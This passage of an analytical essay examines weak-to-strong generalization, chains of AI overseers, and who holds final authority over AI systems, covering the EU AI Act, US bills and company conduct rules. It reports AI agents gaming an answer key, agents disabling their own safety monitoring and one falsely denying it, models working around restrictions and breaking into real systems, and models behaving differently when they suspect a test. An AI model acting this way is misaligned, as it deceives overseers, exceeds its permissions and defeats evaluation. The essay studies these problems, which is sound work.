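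Students nearly always beat their teachers, but the margin depended on the task. On standard language tasks, with the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the student recovered a median of about 25% of the gap. This rose to nearly 80% when training also rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. That result is worrying because, of these tasks, predicting preferences is the closest to judging what people would accept.

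Burns and colleagues also tried a chain in which two models of intermediate size each learned from a weaker model and taught a stronger one. The chain clearly helped with chess puzzles, where students learned badly when taught directly by much weaker teachers. In early tests, it helped only slightly with language tasks and not at all with predicting people's preferences.

A student can also learn to reproduce its teacher's mistakes. With unlimited data, a student that fitted its teacher's labels perfectly would perform no better than the teacher. The reporter that predicts what a person would conclude about the diamond in the vault fails in the same way. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate people more easily than the student models in their experiments imitated small models. Those students had also been trained on a lot of human writing about such tasks, which probably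 made good performance easier to elicit.

Goel and colleagues later found that student models gain more from teacher models that are less like them. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical paper, concludes that a poor teacher limits the student and that too much training on weak labels does harm.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from a teacher's internal states whether each of its labels is right, and kept only the labels the network rated most likely to be right. They then built a chain on chess puzzles, starting with a teacher that solved 6.9% of them. At the end of the chain, the largest model solved 48.2%, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the first teacher's filtered labels. Without the filter, the chain reached 39.1%.

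The filtered chain even beat training on the same number of correct labels, which gave 40.0%. The filter tended to select easier puzzles, and some of the moves it kept were better than the official answers. But the filter had learned from puzzles with known solutions, and it worked less well on a different kind of task. A chain that judges mosquito releases would have few known solutions to learn from.

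### AI systems that look for better teachers

AI systems now do some of this research themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to raise the performance gap recovered on the task of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after spending seven days adjusting earlier methods. The AI agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

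According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Their second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. One of the methods gave no clear improvement when the researchers tried it on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training systems.

The final judge in this experiment was an answer key on a remote server, and the agents found ways to exploit it. Some worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Others bypassed the weak teacher, for instance by running the code that the student was supposed to assess. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and patching the set-up led to new ones. People caught the tricks by inspecting the agents' methods as well as their scores, which took far less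 time than inventing the methods would have. The researchers expect this inspection to get harder as AI systems produce ideas that people can't easily follow.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods significantly reduced these behaviours. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the paper on this work, cautions that the results cover only failures that existing tests can measure and may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

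Anthropic suggests that good weak-to-strong methods could also train AI systems that do research to evaluate vaguer problems. This would extend the chain, because AI systems would find the methods used to train the evaluators of later AI research. In the first experiment, people still gave each agent a different starting direction. Without this, the agents converged on similar ideas and made much less progress. The newsletter Import AI (2026) argues that once machines can choose good directions themselves, people will lose their only meaningful role in this research.

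### What the person at the bottom decides

The biologist might remain the final judge by keeping the right to reject anything the chain approves. But if she can't evaluate the mosquito plan herself, she can only decide whether to believe the chain. If she always believes it, her approval adds nothing. If she relies on her own sense of alarm instead, she may be no better at judging a distant future than an American of 1800 would have been.

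Alternatively, each system might have the authority to approve the next. The biologist then decides only whether to approve the first system, and every later approval follows from that decision. Supporters of such chains consider this an advantage because people have to get only one system right, and that system need not be much more capable than they are.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a full version of such a chain, in which AI systems do almost all the work of building their successors and also make the strategic decisions. It recommends handing over to systems only a little more capable than the job requires, and says they must not be scheming against people. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to well-tested AI systems whose values change as they reflect,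 so a chain of these systems isn't meant to preserve people's present values.

Values could also change without anyone intending it. Each generation of Americans since 1800 raised the next and mostly found it acceptable, yet the Americans of 1800 would have been appalled by those of today. In a chain of AI systems, each overseer might likewise approve of a successor whose values differ slightly from its own. The biologist couldn't tell whether the fifth system's values were better than hers or the result of accumulated small errors.

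An early mistake can also outlast the conditions that caused it. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) describes an experiment in which tampered tests led self-modifying coding agents to adopt unsafe instructions. Later versions kept the instructions even when the tests were clean. The paper also warns that earlier checks may no longer apply to a new version when the evaluator changes along with the system. The biologist's approval of the first system is therefore weak evidence about a fifth system that has had four other overseers.

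A chain can let AI overseers block actions but not approve them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes an AI component that learns from a responsible person's past decisions. It can block or narrow an action at once, but only the person can approve one. If the person always approves a certain kind of action, the component can suggest a standing rule, which takes effect only if the person accepts it.

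Requiring every overseer to approve a plan protects the biologist against one that wrongly approves it, but also blocks more good plans. If five overseers must all approve a plan before she sees it, and each independently blocks 10% of good plans, only 59% of good plans reach her. She makes the final decision on those, but she still depends on the overseers to estimate how many people the mosquito release would save and what else it might kill.

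## Governments and companies with the power to approve or stop AI systems

In practice, a ministry, regulator or court would decide whether to release the mosquitoes, rather than a lone biologist, and the same goes for releasing a powerful AI model. Such an institution needs the authority to decide, the ability to judge and the means to enforce its decision, and it can have any of these without the others. A health minister may have the legal authority to forbid the release even though nobody in the ministry can follow the argument about the gene. A university laboratory might follow the argument perfectly but have no power to forbid anything. Even a ministry with both the authority and good geneticists can't prevent the release if it learns of the plan after the mosquitoes are out.

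### Preventing a failure and finding out about it

Manheim and Homewood divide the supervision of AI systems into control and oversight. Control means the technical and operational measures people put in place before or while a system runs to prevent failures. Oversight happens mostly afterwards or at the level of policy, and is meant to detect failures, repair the damage and give people a reason to avoid the next one. In a hospital, for example, a limit on the dose an infusion pump can deliver is a control, while a committee's review of last month's doses is oversight.

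Oversight can prevent a failure only if it can trigger a control. For example, a tester who finds a dangerous flaw before release needs someone who can hold back the release. Later detection is enough when people can undo the harm, as when a bank reverses a fraudulent payment, but not when they can't, as with a swarm of mosquitoes that can't be recalled. Some systems also act too fast for live supervision. Manheim and Homewood point out that even developers often don't understand the effects of their changes to complex software.

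### Who may say no, and on what evidence

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants, so that people can oversee them in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

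These duties are not yet in force for most of the uses they cover. A 2026 amendment moved the deadline to 2 December 2027 but left the duties unchanged (Jordan Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). Manheim and Homewood object that the Act assumes that human oversight is effective and leaves standards bodies to define what that means.

The Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, differently. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*). It can also ask for access to a model and appoint independent experts to examine it, so it doesn't have to rely only on what the developer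 sends.

The first big test of these powers may come soon. On 4 December Reuters, relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, because AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research and therefore doesn't cover such testing (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, The Next Web, October 2026). If they are right, the Commission has authority over finished products but not over the experiments in which several of these break-ins happened.

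The United States has no comparable law, though Congress has several proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the main ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up a licensing system that requires approval before an advanced model can be sold. Independent organizations would test the models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies use them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

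Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem, but the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately. The bill's sponsors intend this power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

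Anthropic circulated its own draft AI safety bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. The draft would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would not have required evaluators to be licensed. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill then before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic promised to rewrite that part, as The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since published an essay with a five-part plan for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) mentions in *AI #197*.

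| Arrangement | Who can say no | Evidence | Standard | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A person assigned to the system | The system's output and instructions for its use | That person's judgement | Applies to most listed uses from December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | Developer's documents, the Commission's own evaluations | Duties set out in the Act | In force since August 2026 |
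| MONITOR Act | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Tests by independent organizations | Approval before release | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Secretary of Commerce | Tests by government staff inside the company | Government safety standards, or serious and immediate danger in an emergency | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Whatever the government can show | Imminent catastrophic risk | Leaked draft, under revision |

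The arrangements differ most when the evidence about a model is unclear. A licensing system keeps such a model off the market until the developer makes the case for it, whereas Anthropic's draft lets it go on sale unless the government makes the case against it. Suppose the evidence suggests a 30% chance that a model will do harm eight times as great as its benefit. Under the rule for weighing the two kinds of mistake, a judge should approve such a model only if it is at least 89% likely to be good, and so should reject this one, at 70%. A court that asked whether disaster was more likely than not would allow it. The word "imminent" also makes it harder to stop a model whose dangers would take a year to appear.

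Licensing, by contrast, tends to produce too many refusals when the regulator is blamed for every disaster but gets little blame for a delayed medicine. A veto also tempts its holder to block things for reasons other than safety, a moral hazard that Arbital identified in the Last Judge.

For nearly every entry in this table, a court could make the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice can annul the Commission's decisions, and American courts can usually review those of federal agencies. So the final decision on a frontier AI model would often rest with judges who know less about AI than the regulator, which in turn knows less than the developer. Courts deal with this by checking whether the regulator followed the law and reasoned sensibly from the evidence, and they seldom repeat its scientific work. This is a reasonable way to catch a careless or biased regulator, but it is much less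 likely to catch a flaw in the model that the developer, the testers and the regulator all missed.

### Rules for the model itself

A fine can make a company withdraw a product, but an AI agent in the middle of a task stops only if someone cuts off its access or it accepts an order to stop. Companies have begun to write rules that require their models to accept such orders.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI wants its models to serve what people value, within limits that it sets and under human oversight. The models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value, and use judgement when instructions don't cover a situation, as OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

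Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. It requires a model to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when THE Journal described it in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), but the company plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

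A rule of this kind is a goal for training, and models can fall short of it. On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. Such an agent reads into its instructions a permission nobody meant to give, without openly defying anyone, and this is harder to forbid in advance than a refusal to shut down.

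Even perfect obedience would solve only enforcement. An AI system can accept every correction and still do harm if the people correcting it can't tell what needs correcting, as Nayebi's proofs about the off switch showed.

### What an institution adds to one person

An institution has more time than one person. It can spend months on a decision and hire geneticists, engineers and lawyers who each understand part of the problem. It can assign people to argue opposing sides, as courts do, so that someone always has a reason to look for flaws in the developer's case. It can also protect decision-makers from people who would profit from a particular verdict.

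Adding reviewers helps catch only some kinds of mistakes. Manheim and Homewood distinguish a reviewer who overlooks an error from one who lacks the understanding to recognize it. Another reviewer may catch what the first overlooked, but a second person who doesn't understand the system will miss the same errors. In the debate experiments, adding jurors also made a shared misconception more likely to win.

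Pollution inspections provide good evidence that independence matters. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some auditors were assigned to factories at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories they inspected polluted less.

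Any inspection system for AI faces the same conflict of interest. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors have a reason to please them. Government evaluators would not depend on developers for pay, but they would still depend on them for access and for knowing where to look.

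Emissions are also easier to check than AI models. An inspector with a good instrument can measure what comes out of a chimney without understanding the factory. No such instrument exists for many dangers of an AI system, so even an honest auditor can be wrong.

### People who check algorithms

Governments have used algorithms to advise officials for years, and researchers have studied how well those officials supervise the algorithms. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. Worse, he argued, promising human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm and shifts the blame for failures onto the official who was supposed to catch them.

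Green drew partly on his own experiments with Yiling Chen. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), they asked people to predict, with an algorithm's help, whether defendants released before trial would fail to appear in court or be arrested again. Participants did worse than the algorithm alone, and they couldn't tell how accurate its predictions or their own were.

Even when people leave only the forecasts to a machine and keep the value judgements for themselves, the machine can shift those judgements by making one consideration precise and leaving the others vague. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) had 2,140 people make simulated decisions about pretrial release and government loans. Such decisions require weighing risk against other considerations, such as a defendant's liberty or a family's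 need for a new roof. Seeing the algorithm's risk score changed how people weighed them. In the loans task, people became more cautious, although nobody had told them to care more about risk, and this reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%.

Broader evidence supports Green's findings about accuracy. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the system, but adding people tended to lower performance when the system was better.

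These results are discouraging for a final judge, who by assumption faces a more capable system. But the experiments mostly measure average performance on routine decisions, from which we can learn almost nothing about whether people would prevent a catastrophe. A person who prevents one may be well worth having, even if they make a thousand ordinary decisions slightly worse. However, there is little evidence that people would spot the catastrophe.

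Green proposes moving the burden from the person to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that people can supervise it as proposed. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Applying this to Article 14 would mean testing whether overseers catch a system's errors, perhaps by planting some, before relying on their power to stop it.

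### The Medicare portal and the Philadelphia tip

None of this helps an institution that doesn't know what has happened. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the Australian government learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

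In July one of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The company took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable" (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, Fortune, October 2026). The police had the tip in their spam all along, but apparently didn't know it came from an AI system.

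Both governments had plenty of authority over what happened on their own computers, but they lacked information, which for months only the companies could supply. If a fault causes one such incident a week and nobody notices for two months, eight or nine will have happened before anyone can decide to stop the system. The number could be far larger with a system that acts thousands of times a day.

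The SAFE AI Act would require companies to report incidents. That would help when a company knows about an incident and keeps quiet, but this may not have happened in either case. A company can report only what it has found, and Manheim and Homewood warn that firms have an incentive not to look hard for failures. Heavy penalties for reported incidents could strengthen that incentive unless companies are also penalized for failing to look. Evaluators inside the company might find more incidents, and a rule requiring agents to identify themselves when they use other people's websites might also help uncover them.

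After an internal investigation, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which it could do the same day it decided to, without a hearing. Regulators are unlikely to act as quickly as a developer can, which is one reason outside authorities keep relying on the companies they are meant to judge.

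### When the model suspects a test

All the proposals that involve testing assume that a model behaves in tests roughly as it will in use. This is becoming harder to believe. Anthropic rated the risk of dangerous behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, as low. In a deliberately weakened test environment, the model used credentials or files from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But it also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, November 2026). When the UK AI Security Institute tested an early version, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

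The drop from 39% to 3.1% may mean that the model is safer or that it is better at recognizing tests. The results alone can't distinguish between these explanations, for the reason given in Santos-Grueiro's theorem.

A clean test result is weak evidence of safety if an unsafe model usually suspects a test and behaves well when it does. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of breaking a rule in each scenario it takes to be real, and a safe model never breaks one. If the unsafe model never suspects a test, it has only about a 0.5% chance of getting through 50 scenarios without a violation. A regulator who began with even odds that the model was unsafe could lower that estimate to about 0.5% after a clean result. If the unsafe model instead suspects a test in 96% of scenarios, independently each time, and behaves well whenever it does, its chance of a clean result rises to about 82%, and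 the regulator's estimate falls only from 50% to 45%.

In the worst case, a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. A model that mentions a possible test may not do this, just as many people behave the same whether or not they think a camera is on. But the regulator would have to find out whether the model does, and can't do so with more tests of the same kind.

A model can also mistake a real environment for a test and do real damage. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real.

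Evaluators could rely less on staged tests and more on records of real work, where there is no test for the model to detect. This is one reason to place evaluators inside companies. But these records show a dangerous action only after the model has taken it.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies argued publicly about whether people should keep the final say. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026, Axios) reported that some Anthropic employees share the view that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. On this view, once AI prevents disasters or cures diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less if the cars are statistically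 safer.

Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei. In February, he said that AI should take over decisions on which lives depend, once society has had time to adapt. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people, perhaps on principles derived from human values. He also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

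Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in speed or safety would justify giving up legitimate government or people's right to run their own affairs. He compared the question to old arguments for autocracy, which might decide faster but would still be wrong. He said the Axios story had blurred the difference between letting AI govern and letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Even for tasks, he saw reasons to slow down or stop in some cases, such as when AI systems build their successors without enough human supervision. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports these statements and that Axios stood by its story. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to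 AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks.

In early November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence" and that this requirement should ultimately limit AI progress, according to the Free Press Journal's *People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future*. On 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, and that nobody pass a limit without showing that adequate safeguards are in place. Under their proposal, the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

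Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal did not cover where that limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The UK AI Security Institute has found that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor, which suggests that the first limit may already be close.

Amodei and Altman now say much the same thing about who should govern. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different, and that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed. The accusation has some merit, since all these companies sell systems that do more and more without a person. But Amodei's own distinction between governing and doing a task is hard to maintain.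 A system that decides which patients get a scarce transplant is completing a task, but it is also settling a question that a democracy might want to settle for itself.

People could also lose control even if nobody favours it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. He said in a lecture at Harvard that those who share it agree only that this is inevitable, not that it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes a developer at a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule and considers that merely better than everyone dying. Mowshowitz opposes a handover but thinks the pressure towards it will be very strong, and that rejecting a handover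 does not amount to a plan.

### A right to refuse

So far, most of the case for a human judge has depended on how well people judge. Amodei's comparison with autocracy suggests a different argument, that people are entitled to refuse even if they judge badly.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing better than others doesn't give someone the right to rule them. Medicine already follows this principle. A surgeon usually knows far more than the patient about whether an operation is wise, but a competent adult may refuse it, and a surgeon who operates anyway does wrong even if the patient recovers. By the same reasoning, a country could reject a superintelligence's plan to exterminate mosquitoes without having to show that the plan was bad, though the government would still owe its citizens an honest hearing of the evidence.

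If this is right, a veto can be legitimate even when its holder is a less accurate judge than the AI system. The table of verdicts in the off-switch game, where a poor judge was worse than no judge, would then measure only part of what matters.

The strongest reply is that a government, unlike a patient, refuses on everyone's behalf. If it turns down the mosquito release out of ignorance, children who had no part in the decision will die of malaria, many of them perhaps in neighbouring countries whose citizens couldn't vote on it. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011) that people have a right that anyone who holds power over them uses it competently. On that view, an incompetent veto wrongs the people it harms, even if it is defended as self-determination. The deaths become harder to justify as the system's advice becomes more reliable.

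This reply is strong where people can check the system's record. A minister would need a very good reason to ignore a system whose forecasts had proved right in a hundred smaller releases. Similarly, the example of self-driving cars is persuasive because anyone can count crashes. But Brennan's principle also applies to a machine that holds power. Whoever gives it authority must have good grounds to believe that it is competent and that its goals match people's. For a decision with no track record, such as how a society should live in 200 years, the people who would have to certify the machine are the same weak judges it is supposed to replace.

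A people could also use its right of self-determination to hand the decision to an AI system. Voters already delegate decisions to central banks and courts, and a vote to let an AI system manage malaria control would be no less legitimate. The arrangement would stay legitimate only while voters could take the power back. An irreversible handover would bind later generations who never agreed to it, just as a veto by the Americans of 1800 would have bound those of 2000.

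If the final say over an AI system is justified by the consent of the people affected, a chief executive who decides whether to release a model doesn't have that consent either. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) objects that nobody voted to build machines to replace people, and doubts that people would if asked.

Legitimacy can erode even if every law stays in force. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to write, interpret and administer more and more of the law, including the rules that govern AI. Many theories of why people should obey the law depend on other people having made it. If one AI system drafts a thousand pages of legislation, a second advises parliament to pass it and a third summarizes the objections, parliament's vote still counts as formal consent. But its members might understand the legislation no better than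 the New York legislators who voted for Robert Moses's bills without realizing how much power the bills gave him.
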